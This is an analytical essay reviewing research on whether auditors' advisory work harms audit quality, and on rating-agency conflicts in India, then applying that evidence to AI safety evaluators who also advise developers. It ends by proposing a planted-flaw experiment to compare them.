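A higher fee ratio means that more of the auditor's income from a client comes from advice, so the ratio roughly measures how much the auditor would lose by annoying the managers who buy that advice. Total fees should be a better measure, since an auditor that loses the client loses the audit fee too. But when Habib used total fees, the average correlation over 16 studies fell to 0.009, indistinguishable from zero, and higher total fees went with slightly smaller accruals. If auditors had commonly been giving in to their biggest clients, higher total fees should have gone with larger accruals. However, larger clients also tend to have steadier accounts and more people watching them, so this evidence against economic dependence is suggestive at best.

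The fee ratio is a much poorer measure of self-review. Two companies that each pay their auditor $1 million for an audit and $1 million for advice both have a ratio of 0.5. If one bought a market study for a new product and the other bought a computer system that values its inventory, only the second company's auditor has to check its own firm's work. A third company might pay $1 million for its audit and just $50,000 to have its auditor value a difficult asset. Its ratio would be below 0.05, but its auditor would be judging its own valuation. The data also don't show whether the same people did the advising and the auditing.

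Grouping these companies together makes any effect of self-review look smaller. Suppose one client in ten buys a service that the auditor later has to check, and this causes an extra ten in every hundred of those audits to fail. Across all clients, that is one extra failure per hundred audits. Researchers who sorted the clients by fee ratio would probably see an even smaller effect, because some of the harmful services are cheap and many harmless ones are expensive.

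Studies of particular services are more informative, though there are few of them:

- Computer systems. Kinney and colleagues found no link between fees for designing financial systems and restatements. Kevin Koh, Shiva Rajgopal and Suraj Srinivasan (2013) went back to fees that American companies disclosed between 1978 and 1980, long before the scandals and the ban. Clients that bought computer services from their auditor had better accounts by two measures.
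- Internal audit. Kinney and colleagues again found no link with restatements, and Douglas Prawitt and colleagues (2012) found a lower risk of misleading reports when the auditor also did the internal audit.
- Actuarial work. Insurers have to estimate how much money they will need for future claims. Jennifer Gaver and Jeffrey Paterson (2014) found that these estimates were worse when the auditor had also provided actuarial services.

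The case of the insurers most closely matches the self-review threat. The actuary's estimate goes straight into the accounts and depends heavily on judgment, and the auditor must then decide whether it is adequate. The less accurate tax estimates in the two recent American studies fit the same pattern. A new computer system is different because a good one reduces errors no matter who checks it, and that benefit could hide a loss of rigor in the audit.

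None of these studies fully separates the effect of self-review from the effect of fees, because the auditors were paid for the work they later reviewed. A better test would compare clients that paid their auditors the same amount for advice, some for work that fed into the accounts and others for work that didn't. If self-review is the problem, the first group should have worse audits. Kinney and colleagues came closest to this test by separating the types of service. They found that the leftover category of services was associated with more restatements, but system design work, which the auditors would have had to check, was not.

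## Firm-wide effects, outside confidence and what followed the bans

Studies that compare clients by how much advice they buy cannot detect a harm that reaches all of an auditor's clients. If a large advisory business makes a whole audit firm less careful, clients that buy only the audit suffer too, and a client-level ban may not protect them, though a firm-level ban would. The choice between these bans and a firewall depends partly on what happens to clients that buy no advice, whether outsiders trust the audits, and what changed after governments banned some of the advice.

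### Audit offices that sell a lot of advice

In *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality* (2021), the American accounting researchers Erik Beardsley, Andrew Imdieke and Thomas Omer looked for this kind of harm. They studied audit offices, the local branches of audit firms. They measured each office's focus on advice by the total non-audit fees its audit clients paid, then checked how often those clients restated their accounts. Their data contained 29,502 observations from 2005 to 2015.

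Clients of audit offices that concentrated more on advice restated their accounts more often, even after controlling for how much advice each client bought. This was also true among clients that bought very little advice. Roddel (2020), in *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows*, reports that quality fell once fees for tax work and other advice made up about a quarter of what an office's audit clients paid it.

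The researchers' explanation is distraction. Partners who sell and supervise advisory projects have less time for audits, including audits of companies that have nothing to do with those projects. Dependence on advisory fees can't easily explain errors at a client that pays for little except its audit. Self-review can't easily explain them either, because the auditor has given that client almost no advice to review.

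Low audit fees could explain part of the result. Beardsley, Omer and Dennis Lassila found in an earlier study of 561 audit offices, described in the University of Notre Dame's *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer*, that when clients pushed down audit fees, offices put more effort into selling advice, which is more profitable. An office in that position has two reasons to do worse audits. Its partners are busy with advisory work, and it may spend fewer hours on an audit that pays less. A ban on advice would deal only with the demands on partners' time.

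In *Distracted Auditors*, Hadjigavriel, Hansen and Vazquez tested the distraction explanation in a setting that didn't involve advice. They studied years when an audit client faced a lawsuit unrelated to accounting, which draws the auditor's attention to that client. In those years, clients in a different city from the auditor's office restated their accounts more often than clients in the same city. This makes the distraction explanation more believable, but it also means that auditors lose focus for reasons no rule on advice would affect.

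### Advice sold to companies the firm does not audit

The office study counted only advice that auditors sold to companies they audited. Banning auditors from selling any advice to those companies would stop that work, so the finding doesn't show that auditors should also stop advising everyone else. Two other studies bear more directly on that question, and their results conflict.

Lisic, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?*, measured consulting as a share of each audit firm's US revenue, including consulting for companies it did not audit. Their data covered 46,864 company-years from 2000 to 2013. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, firms with a larger consulting share missed more errors. A share 33 percentage points higher went with about 48% higher odds of a misstatement. For a company with a 15% chance of misstated accounts,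 the average at the time, that would mean a chance of about 21%. After the Act, a share 28 points higher went with less than 1% higher odds.

The later result is more informative than many findings of no effect, because the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. At the upper end of the range consistent with the data, moving from an audit firm at the 25th percentile of consulting share to one at the 75th would raise a company's chance of a misstatement by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 11.6% after the Act.

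The earlier result is less solid than the 48% suggests. A few large firms audited most of the companies, so the about 10,900 observations from before the Act mostly compare a handful of consulting businesses. When Lisic and colleagues counted each audit firm once a year, the harm before the Act was no longer statistically significant. It was significant again when they kept only the larger firms, but that left just 23 observations.

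If the change after 2002 is real, the most likely reason is that the firms' consultants had found other customers. Non-audit services other than tax fell from 25.9% of what the average public audit client paid its auditor before the Act to 1.4% afterwards. Firms went on to sell a great deal of consulting to companies they didn't audit, with no detectable damage to their audits. But the Act also gave auditors a regulator that inspected their work, and those inspections may have prevented some damage.

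*The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4 and Audit Quality* (Maksymov, 2020) summarizes a study that found harm in the same period. In that study, He, Imdieke and two colleagues examined 63 consulting businesses that the Big Four bought between 2007 and 2015. The Big Four now sell most of their consulting to companies they don't audit. Consultants who join through a purchase usually move into the local audit office, so the researchers looked at the audit office in the city where each consulting business had its headquarters. They compared the change in severe errors in the accounts that office audited after the purchase with the change at other offices. They counted an error as severe only if it made a company tell investors to stop relying on its earlier accounts.

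Severe errors became more likely after a firm bought a consulting business unrelated to auditing, and less likely after it bought one with relevant skills, such as data analysis. In interviews, 17 audit partners and directors explained how both could happen. Office leaders may ask audit partners to help the new consultants win projects, which takes time and makes the office more commercial. Consultants with useful skills can make up for this by helping with audits, though the interviewees said consultants generally have little incentive to do so.

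These opposite effects could explain why Lisic and colleagues found no effect after 2002. A firm-wide figure combines offices that gained data analysts with offices that gained consultants of no use to their auditors, and the two effects may cancel out. But 63 purchases is a small number to divide into two groups. The firms also chose where to buy, and a fast-growing city that attracts consultants may also have more companies with complicated accounts.

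The office study may mostly measure the effect of tax advice. With other services down to 1.4% of the average client's bill, an office that earned a quarter of its fees from non-audit work was probably selling a lot of tax services, which the American ban allows. Companies that buy tax services from their auditor tend to have fewer restatements. This seems to contradict the office study, but both findings could be right if the company that buys the advice benefits from what its auditor learns, while the office's other clients get less attention.

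### Whether investors trust the audit

A thorough and honest audit is of little use to outsiders who don't believe it. Investors who distrust a company's accounts will pay less for its shares, and lenders may charge it more, even if its auditor missed nothing. Honest auditors also lose out, because investors can't tell them from lenient ones and have no reason to pay extra for their work.

Researchers often measure investors' trust by how far a share price moves when a company announces an unexpectedly high or low profit. Francis and Ke (2006), in *Disclosure of fees paid to auditors and the market valuation of earnings surprises*, start from a model in which investors pass on only part of the surprise to the price:

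part passed on = U / (U + N)

U is how uncertain investors are about the company's future cash flows, and N is the error they expect in the reported profit. Suppose a surprise would justify a $1 rise in the share price if investors trusted the accounts completely. With U = 4 and N = 1, the price rises by 80 cents. If news about the auditor's fees makes investors expect more error, so that N = 2, it rises by 67 cents.

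Francis and Ke tested this on 3,133 American companies, using 16,910 quarterly profit announcements from the year before and the year after each company first published its auditor's fees. They counted a company as a heavy buyer of advice if it paid its auditor more than $1,074,000 for non-audit services and those fees made up more than 57.4% of the auditor's total bill.

Investors reacted less to the heavy buyers' profits only after the fees became public. For example, if a heavy buyer with a $100 share price beat forecasts by 10 cents a share, about the median surprise in the sample, its shares rose about 6 cents more than those of a similar company before disclosure, a difference only weakly distinguishable from chance. After disclosure, they rose about 9 cents less. The drop came from companies with large accruals, where managers have the most freedom to shape the figures and a trusted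 auditor matters most.

This looks like a response to the fees themselves, since the same companies had no discount a few months earlier. It suggests that investors use precise, standardized disclosures, although laboratory subjects discounted conflicted advice too little. It doesn't show that the discount was the right size. Francis and Ke acknowledge that something else in those unusual years might explain the change. They also found the result only when they singled out companies above a certain level of fees, not when they used the amount of fees as a continuous measure.

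Later studies found less distrust. Ghosh, Kallapur and Moon's *Audit and non-audit fees and capital market perceptions of auditor independence* used the same kind of measure for 2001 to 2006 and found no relation between it and the fee ratio. Lisic and colleagues, with 27,124 observations, found that before the Act investors reacted less to the profits of companies whose audit firms did more consulting. They found no such link after the Act, and the largest effect consistent with their data was about 2 cents on a $100 share. But investors still reacted less when a company itself bought more non-tax advice from its auditor.

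According to Eilifsen, Quick and colleagues (2018), German investors viewed large non-audit fees negatively in an earlier period but positively from 2010 to 2015, mainly because they approved of tax services. Distrust therefore seems to depend on the kind of advice, and perhaps on how recently an audit scandal was in the news.

Investors also seem to have welcomed the European Union's plan to restrict advice. Horton, Tsipouridou and Wood (2017), in *European Market Reaction to Audit Reforms*, estimated that news about the proposals raised the total value of the European stock market by about €109 billion. They traced the gain to the ban on non-audit services and the cap on fees. It was greatest for companies with unreliable accounts, as one would expect if investors hoped for better audits. The total is much less certain than this pattern, because the proposals appeared during the euro area's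 debt crisis, when share prices moved sharply for other reasons.

### After the American ban

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost ended auditors' sales of consulting to the public companies they audited, as intended, but it didn't permanently shrink the firms' consulting businesses. Among the 100 largest American accounting firms, consulting brought in most of the revenue in 2000 but as little as 21% between 2004 and 2009, according to Lisic and colleagues. By 2015 it was again the largest source of revenue, slightly ahead of auditing.

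The accounts also improved. In the same researchers' data, companies misstated their accounts in 15.0% of years before the Act and 11.6% afterwards. It would be a mistake to give the ban all the credit for this, because a great deal else changed at about the same time:

- The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which began inspecting auditors.
- Companies needed more assurance about their internal controls, so auditing rose to almost 54% of the large firms' revenue by 2007.
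- Arthur Andersen collapsed, which showed the other firms what a failed audit could cost them.
- EY, KPMG and PwC sold or spun off their consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002, partly under pressure from regulators and investors.

A better test comes from a narrower change, the oversight board's restrictions on the tax services that auditors could sell to their clients. Clive Lennox (2016) compared companies affected by the restrictions with others and, as Lisic and colleagues report, found no change in misstatements, tax-related misstatements or warnings that a company might fail. This is some of the best evidence that banning a service can leave audit quality unchanged. But it covers only tax work, where the knowledge an auditor gains may offset any harm to its independence.

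The ban also affected which companies a firm could audit. PwC bought the consulting firm Booz in April 2014. Hillshire Brands, an American food company, had a consulting agreement with Booz and was an audit client of PwC, so it announced that PwC would no longer be its auditor. An audit firm may even prefer this outcome. Colorado State University's *Research sees shift in strategy among Big Four accounting consulting firms* explains that moving from audit to consulting often makes business sense for both the firm and the client, because audits earn lower margins and carry more risk. A large company that buys consulting from two of the Big Four can choose a Big Four auditor only from the other two, and one of those may already audit its main competitor.

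### After the European reform

Evidence from Europe is harder to interpret because the reform that took effect in 2016 combined the ban and the fee cap with a requirement to change audit firms periodically. The European Parliament's *EU Statutory Audit Reform* (2019) found that audit costs rose, auditors earned less from advising their audit clients, and firms outside the Big Four gained some market share. Joint audits, in which two firms share the work, also became more common.

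The duty to change auditor could explain the higher costs even if the ban had no effect, because a new auditor needs extra time to learn how a company works. A new auditor may also find mistakes that the old one missed, so corrections can rise while audits are improving, which could distort comparisons of audit quality.

Accountancy Europe's *Study on EU Statutory Audit Reform* points out that the Parliament's study did not test whether the reform caused these changes or measure its effect on audit quality. Accountancy Europe represents the profession and has an interest in lighter rules, but the criticisms are fair. The Parliament's study also came very soon after the reform and covered only listed companies, leaving out unlisted banks and insurers that are subject to the rules.

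A later study for the European Commission, ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive*, concluded that the reform had made auditors more independent but had not increased competition as intended. Most companies that changed auditor chose the same type of firm as before, and the Big Four kept a high share of the market. Companies often invited smaller firms to bid, but those firms were less likely to take part and win when the company was more complex. Audit committee members thought the duty to change firms had improved audits, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent.

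Some companies also lost useful knowledge because of the reform. Gabrielli, Vito and Greco (2025), in *Tax Consequences of Auditor-Provided Tax Services Prohibition*, found that the European limits on tax advice had both intended and unintended effects on companies' taxes. Auditors who specialized in tax or in the client's industry partly made up for what companies lost when their auditors stopped advising them.

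### Which rule each finding supports

The firm-wide study by Lisic and colleagues supports a client-level ban, because consulting for companies that a firm did not audit caused no detectable harm after 2002. Investors' reactions to the American fee disclosures and the European proposals also support one. Lennox's result and the German findings suggest that such a ban could exempt some tax work, but it should still cover tax advice that the auditor will later have to check.

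The study of audit offices supports a wider rule than either America or Europe has. The American list doesn't limit how much permitted work an office does, and the European cap applies to each client separately. If an office has ten clients that each pay $1 million for the audit and $500,000 for permitted advice, every client is below the 70% cap. Yet the office earns a third of its fees from advice, well above the quarter at which Beardsley and colleagues found harm. A limit on the whole office would work better. Britain's ring-fencing principles include a similar rule that at least 75% of an audit practice's revenue must come from audits, though that figure doesn't measure quite the same thing.

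The study of consulting purchases mostly supports a firewall. If audit partners did not have to win work for consultants and their pay did not depend on it, the office could avoid much of the distraction while auditors still called on data specialists. A firm-level ban would also end the distraction, but it would remove the consultants whose arrival was associated with fewer severe errors.

The case for a firm-level ban therefore rests on the purchases unrelated to auditing, and on companies' choice of auditors. PwC gave up Hillshire's audit to keep a consulting contract, which an audit firm with no consulting business would never have to do. But if firms find consulting more profitable, a firm-level ban might lead some of them to stop auditing, leaving companies with even fewer auditors to choose from.

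## How far the audit evidence applies to AI testing

People who propose rules for AI evaluators often borrow them from auditing. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite the American ban on auditors selling certain services to their audit clients. They conclude that, "by the same logic," AI evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. In its plan for a common fund, Tech Policy Press claims that audit research shows financial conflicts "systematically bias findings toward management-friendly outcomes."

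In audit research, the average link between advisory fees and bad audits is close to zero. This doesn't mean that AI evaluators can safely test what they helped to make, because most of the differences between auditing and AI testing make self-review more dangerous in AI. But a ban on self-review would also have greater drawbacks in AI because of the shortage of experts.

### Advice on the thing being tested

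Since 2002, American auditors have sold little advice to the companies they audit except on tax, which is only one part of the accounts. AI evaluators more often advise on the same thing they later test, such as a classifier, a model's training or the evaluation behind a safety claim.

For this reason, averages from auditing probably understate the problem in AI testing. In the earlier example, one client in ten bought a service that the auditor later had to check, and self-review caused one extra failure per hundred audits overall. If six in ten of an AI evaluator's clients bought such a service, the same bias would cause six extra failures per hundred tests.

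The most relevant audit studies are the few in which the advice went straight into the accounts. Some found worse estimates of insurance claims and tax, while studies of advice on computer systems found no harm. Advice on an AI safeguard partly resembles both kinds of work. Listing likely attacks requires judgment, as does estimating future insurance claims. But a well-built classifier reduces misuse no matter who tests it, just as a good accounting system reduces errors.

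Advisers also learn more about a system by working on it, which is a reason to let them test it. This advantage is modest, because the developer can give another tester the files and let that tester question the adviser.

Organization size also affects how far the audit evidence applies. A Big Four auditor may never have met the consultants whose work they check, and the firm can survive losing almost any client. At an AI evaluator with 30 employees, the advisers and testers probably know each other well, and a handful of developers may provide most of the income. Self-review and economic dependence could therefore be bigger problems than at the large firms that audit most listed companies, although evaluators that don't charge developers avoid much of the dependence.

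### Who notices a bad test

Auditors know that somebody may check their work. Inspectors read their files, investors sue them, and clients sometimes go bankrupt or have to correct their accounts. These pressures may help explain why large consulting businesses at audit firms did no detectable harm to audits after 2002.

AI evaluators face few such pressures. According to Kalkar and colleagues, nobody has yet created the criteria or institutions needed to accredit them. A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct, so an evaluator that carelessly overlooked a weakness in its own classifier could not be sued for it.

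Charnock and colleagues suggest, with good reason, shielding evaluators from liability for testing and reporting within agreed limits, because legal risk might otherwise lead them to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. But a law could stop developers from suing over a harsh report and still let injured people sue over a careless one.

Suppose a lenient audit has a one-in-five chance of being discovered and would cost the firm $50 million if it were. The expected cost is $10 million, far more than most consulting contracts are worth. If a lenient AI test has a one-in-fifty chance of being discovered and would then cost the evaluator $5 million in lost work, the expected cost is only $100,000, which a single contract to tune a classifier could cover.

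Penalties deter deliberate leniency better than they prevent honest mistakes. But honest testers also benefit when their mistakes are discovered, because they learn what they overlooked. An auditor whose client suddenly goes bankrupt has reason to review the audit, but the evaluator whose threat list omitted two kinds of attack might go on using that list for years.

A failure after release doesn't always show that the test was bad. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that test results may reveal little about a model outside the settings where it was tested. An evaluator can therefore often say, perhaps correctly, that the model failed in conditions the test didn't cover.

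AI also lacks a good equivalent of the restatement, the public correction that many audit researchers use as a sign of a bad audit. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations of frontier AI. For 154 of them, it found no specific and proportionate response that the developer had publicly linked to the finding. Developers may have fixed some of these problems quietly, but outsiders can't learn from a quiet fix whether earlier testers had missed the problem.

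In one respect, AI tests are easier to check than audits. The public can't inspect a company's books, but once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can attack its safeguards. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that users run into problems that nobody could fully anticipate during development. If many people report flaws, an evaluator that missed an obvious one may soon be embarrassed.

This check doesn't work for models that developers use only internally, or for dangerous abilities that few people know how to test. It also depends on the developer tolerating it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. On balance, the lack of reliable checks is a reason to be stricter with AI evaluators than with auditors.

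### When tests leak into training

A company that knows which warehouses its auditor will visit can fill those and neglect the rest, but the auditor can visit different ones next year. This problem is harder in AI testing, because a model can learn the test and do well on it without improving elsewhere.

Suppose an evaluator gives a developer training examples, and 300 of them also appear among the 1,000 harmful prompts the evaluator later uses to test the model. If the model refuses 95% of the prompts it trained on and 60% of the others, it scores 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. The evaluator would overstate the model's refusal rate on new harmful requests by 10.5 percentage points, even if it was not lenient.

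Exact copies of test questions are fairly easy to remove from training data, but similarities that come from shared writing habits are not. If the same people write the training examples and the test, the model may learn to refuse requests phrased their way and still answer the same requests in other words. A firewall helps if it keeps the people who write training examples apart from those who write the test and stops them from sharing templates.

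Keeping a test secret also helps, but developers can learn about it from their scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers and 13 benchmarks, or sets of test questions. The developers couldn't see exactly how much each benchmark rewarded skills such as coding or safety, so they guessed. After each round, they compared their scores with their predictions and adjusted their guesses.

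In the simulation, replacing public benchmarks with partly private ones narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in reality. Still, an adviser could tell a developer directly what the simulated companies had to work out from many rounds of scores.

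Secret tests also make favoritism harder to detect, because outsiders can't see the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that private evaluators with financial ties to developers might choose criteria that suit certain models.

The risk of leakage is a strong reason to stop evaluators from supplying training data or practice tests to developers whose models they test. It matters much less for other advice, such as how to protect a model's weights from theft.

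### The cost of excluding an expert

When a rule stops one of the Big Four from auditing a company, the company can turn to the other three, though some may have conflicts of their own. A developer that needs someone to test a biological weapons classifier may have no other qualified evaluator to turn to. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors.

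A less expert outsider could do a worse job than a biased adviser. If the adviser would find 80% of the serious flaws and honestly report 85% of those, readers would learn about 68%. An outsider who reports everything they find would have to find more than 68% for the ban to improve the test.

A replacement also needs time to learn how the developer's systems work, which Charnock and colleagues count as a drawback of rotating evaluators. Without accreditation, the developer and the public can't easily tell whether the replacement is competent.

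The small pool also weakens the case for a ban because evaluators and developers' staff often share friends and ideas about which risks matter. An outside tester may therefore overlook the same attacks as the adviser.

Even so, many people in the field seem willing to accept some of these drawbacks. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant commercial business with the developer. The shortage may also ease as more people train as evaluators, so it supports temporary exemptions better than it supports permanently letting evaluators test their own work.

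### Credit ratings in India

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Like many AI evaluators, they are usually hired by the organization they judge, while outsiders rely on the result. Some also sell advice to that organization. Unlike most AI test results, a rating can be checked fairly clearly against whether the company later defaults.

In 2010, India's securities regulator made rating agencies disclose which companies also bought other services from them. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses these disclosures to study 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015. Only 473 of them at some point bought other services, which included consulting, risk management and computer services.

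Many Indian companies get ratings from more than one agency, so Baghai and Becker could compare two agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year when only one of them also sold the company other services. Audit researchers can rarely do this, because a company normally has only one auditor.

Agencies that sold a company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't. A notch is one step on a 20-step scale from AAA down to default, so the difference is equivalent to rating three in ten of these companies one step higher. Companies that paid more for the services also got higher ratings.

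Baghai and Becker found that companies that bought other services had ratings about three notches better than companies that didn't, even after accounting for industry. Most of that gap disappeared when they compared ratings of the same company, which suggests that the buyers were mostly stronger companies to begin with. In audit studies that compare different companies, such a difference could easily look like an effect of advice, or hide a small effect.

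The difference was larger where a better rating was worth more. Indian mutual funds, for example, can't buy debt rated below BBB-. Among companies with conflicting ratings near this or another important threshold, the agency selling other services gave a rating about one notch higher. Baghai and Becker advise caution with this result because they chose which companies to include based on the ratings.

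Companies that bought services from the agency defaulted within a year about one percentage point more often than others with the same rating. The average default rate in the whole sample was 3.8%. If the agency had rated these companies higher because it learned something good about them while advising them, they should have defaulted no more often than the others.

This part of the study is less well controlled. A company either defaults or doesn't, whichever agency rated it, so Baghai and Becker had to compare different companies with the same rating. Among companies rated below BBB-, the gap was about 12 percentage points, but that figure is based on only about 45 of 6,597 observations.

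The agencies had firewalls, sold their other services through separate subsidiaries, and had to disclose these sales, but the ratings were still higher. This is evidence that firewalls and disclosure don't remove the whole problem. They may have reduced it, but there are no figures for what the same agencies would have done without them.

Baghai and Becker can't tell whether the agencies were lenient with good customers or whether the customers had learned how to get a high rating from the agencies' models. The second explanation resembles a developer learning from its adviser how to pass a test. A client-level ban would address both problems, but a firewall would do little about the second if the consultants already understood the models.

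The study measures payments, so it is better evidence about economic dependence than about self-review. But rating agencies have also had trouble with self-review. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some advised banks on how to design securities that would get the desired rating, then rated those securities. Robin Monro-Davies, then head of the rating agency Fitch, had warned in 2001 that if an agency promises a company a top rating, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards."

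In 2009, American regulators barred credit rating agencies from rating their own work or an affiliate's. The regulators still let agencies explain their concerns during the rating process, even though clients can adjust their securities in response. As in AI testing, it can be hard to tell when this feedback becomes advice.

In some ways, rating agencies are more like AI evaluators than auditors are. India had only six recognized agencies, and a rating, like many AI tests, is a prediction about future behavior. Clients can try to game both. But new training examples shape a classifier more directly than most consulting and computer services shape what an agency rates, so the problem could be worse in AI.

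The agencies were also for-profit businesses with a lot to gain from selling advice. By 2013, ratings brought in only 36% of revenue at CRISIL, the largest agency. The results are therefore a better guide to companies such as Apollo and Irregular than to METR or a government institute. Defaults are also easier to observe than missed AI capabilities. If ratings were biased even though defaults could expose them, there is little reason to expect AI evaluators with similar conflicts of interest to be less biased.

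### The missing evidence on AI evaluators

No one seems to have published a comparison of evaluators that advised on a model with evaluators that didn't. The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic show what overlaps exist, but nobody knows what a different tester would have reported.

The Belfer Center researchers collected 1,120 separate findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Someone could take a first look at the effect of advisory work by recording which evaluators had earlier advised the developer, then comparing how many serious problems they and the other evaluators reported. But advisers may work with more careful developers or test newer models, so this comparison could mislead in the same way as the audit studies.

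Having several evaluators test the same model would be better. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to embed at least two organizations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. If two evaluators examined the same safeguard and only one had helped design it, their reports would allow a comparison like the one in India. At present, embedded evaluators mostly have different tasks and access.

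### An experiment with planted flaws

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement with an experiment. They would recruit two equally qualified teams and choose at random which one advises a developer on a safeguard. Both teams would then test the same model, with the same access, files and time. The researchers would score their reports against flaws they had planted.

If researchers plant a flaw after the advisers have finished, finding it doesn't require the advisers to admit a mistake. The researchers should therefore put some flaws into the material they give the advisers at the start, such as a threat list with a gap or a guide with a wrong label. Any that the advisers miss become part of the advisers' own design. The researchers should plant other flaws in parts of the system that the advisers never touch.

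Suppose the part the advisers worked on and the part they didn't each have ten flaws when testing begins. The advisers report four flaws in their own part and seven in the other, while the outsiders report six in each. The totals are almost the same, 11 for the advisers and 12 for the outsiders. But the advisers do better than the outsiders on other people's work and worse on their own, which is the pattern self-review should produce.

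The teams should record every attack they try, to show whether the advisers overlooked a flaw or found it and left it out of the report. The people scoring the reports shouldn't know which team wrote them, and should count false alarms so that a team can't win by reporting everything.

Two more tests would help to compare all the proposed rules. In one, the advisers' colleagues would test the safeguard without seeing the advisers' files. In the other, the advisers would test a safeguard from a developer they had never advised. Each result would favor a different rule:

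| Result | Position it would favor |
|---|---|
| Advisers report fewer flaws in their own work than outsiders do, and their colleagues do little better | Client-level ban |
| Advisers do worse on their own work, but their colleagues do as well as outsiders | Firewall |
| Advisers also do worse than outsiders at a developer they never advised | Firm-level ban |
| Advisers find as many flaws as outsiders but leave some out or play them down | Outside review of test records |
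| Advisers report at least as many flaws as outsiders, even in their own work | Letting testers also advise |

One trial wouldn't be enough, because one team might simply be better. If outsiders report 60% of the flaws in the advised part and advisers report 45%, the researchers would need roughly 170 flaws in that part for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten in each trial, they would need 17 trials, and probably more because results from the same team tend to be similar. If each team's test cost $300,000, the 34 tests would cost more than $10 million. Shorter tests on small models would be cheaper but less realistic.

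Teams may also try harder if they know someone has planted flaws. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding practice cases in evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. That would make the experiment more realistic, but the developer would have to make sure it never released the flawed version.

The basic experiment would measure self-review better than economic dependence, since neither team would have a future contract at stake. The researchers could test economic dependence too by letting the developer read the reports and then choose one team for further paid work. If both teams became more lenient, separating advice from testing wouldn't be enough, and someone other than the developer would need to choose the tester.
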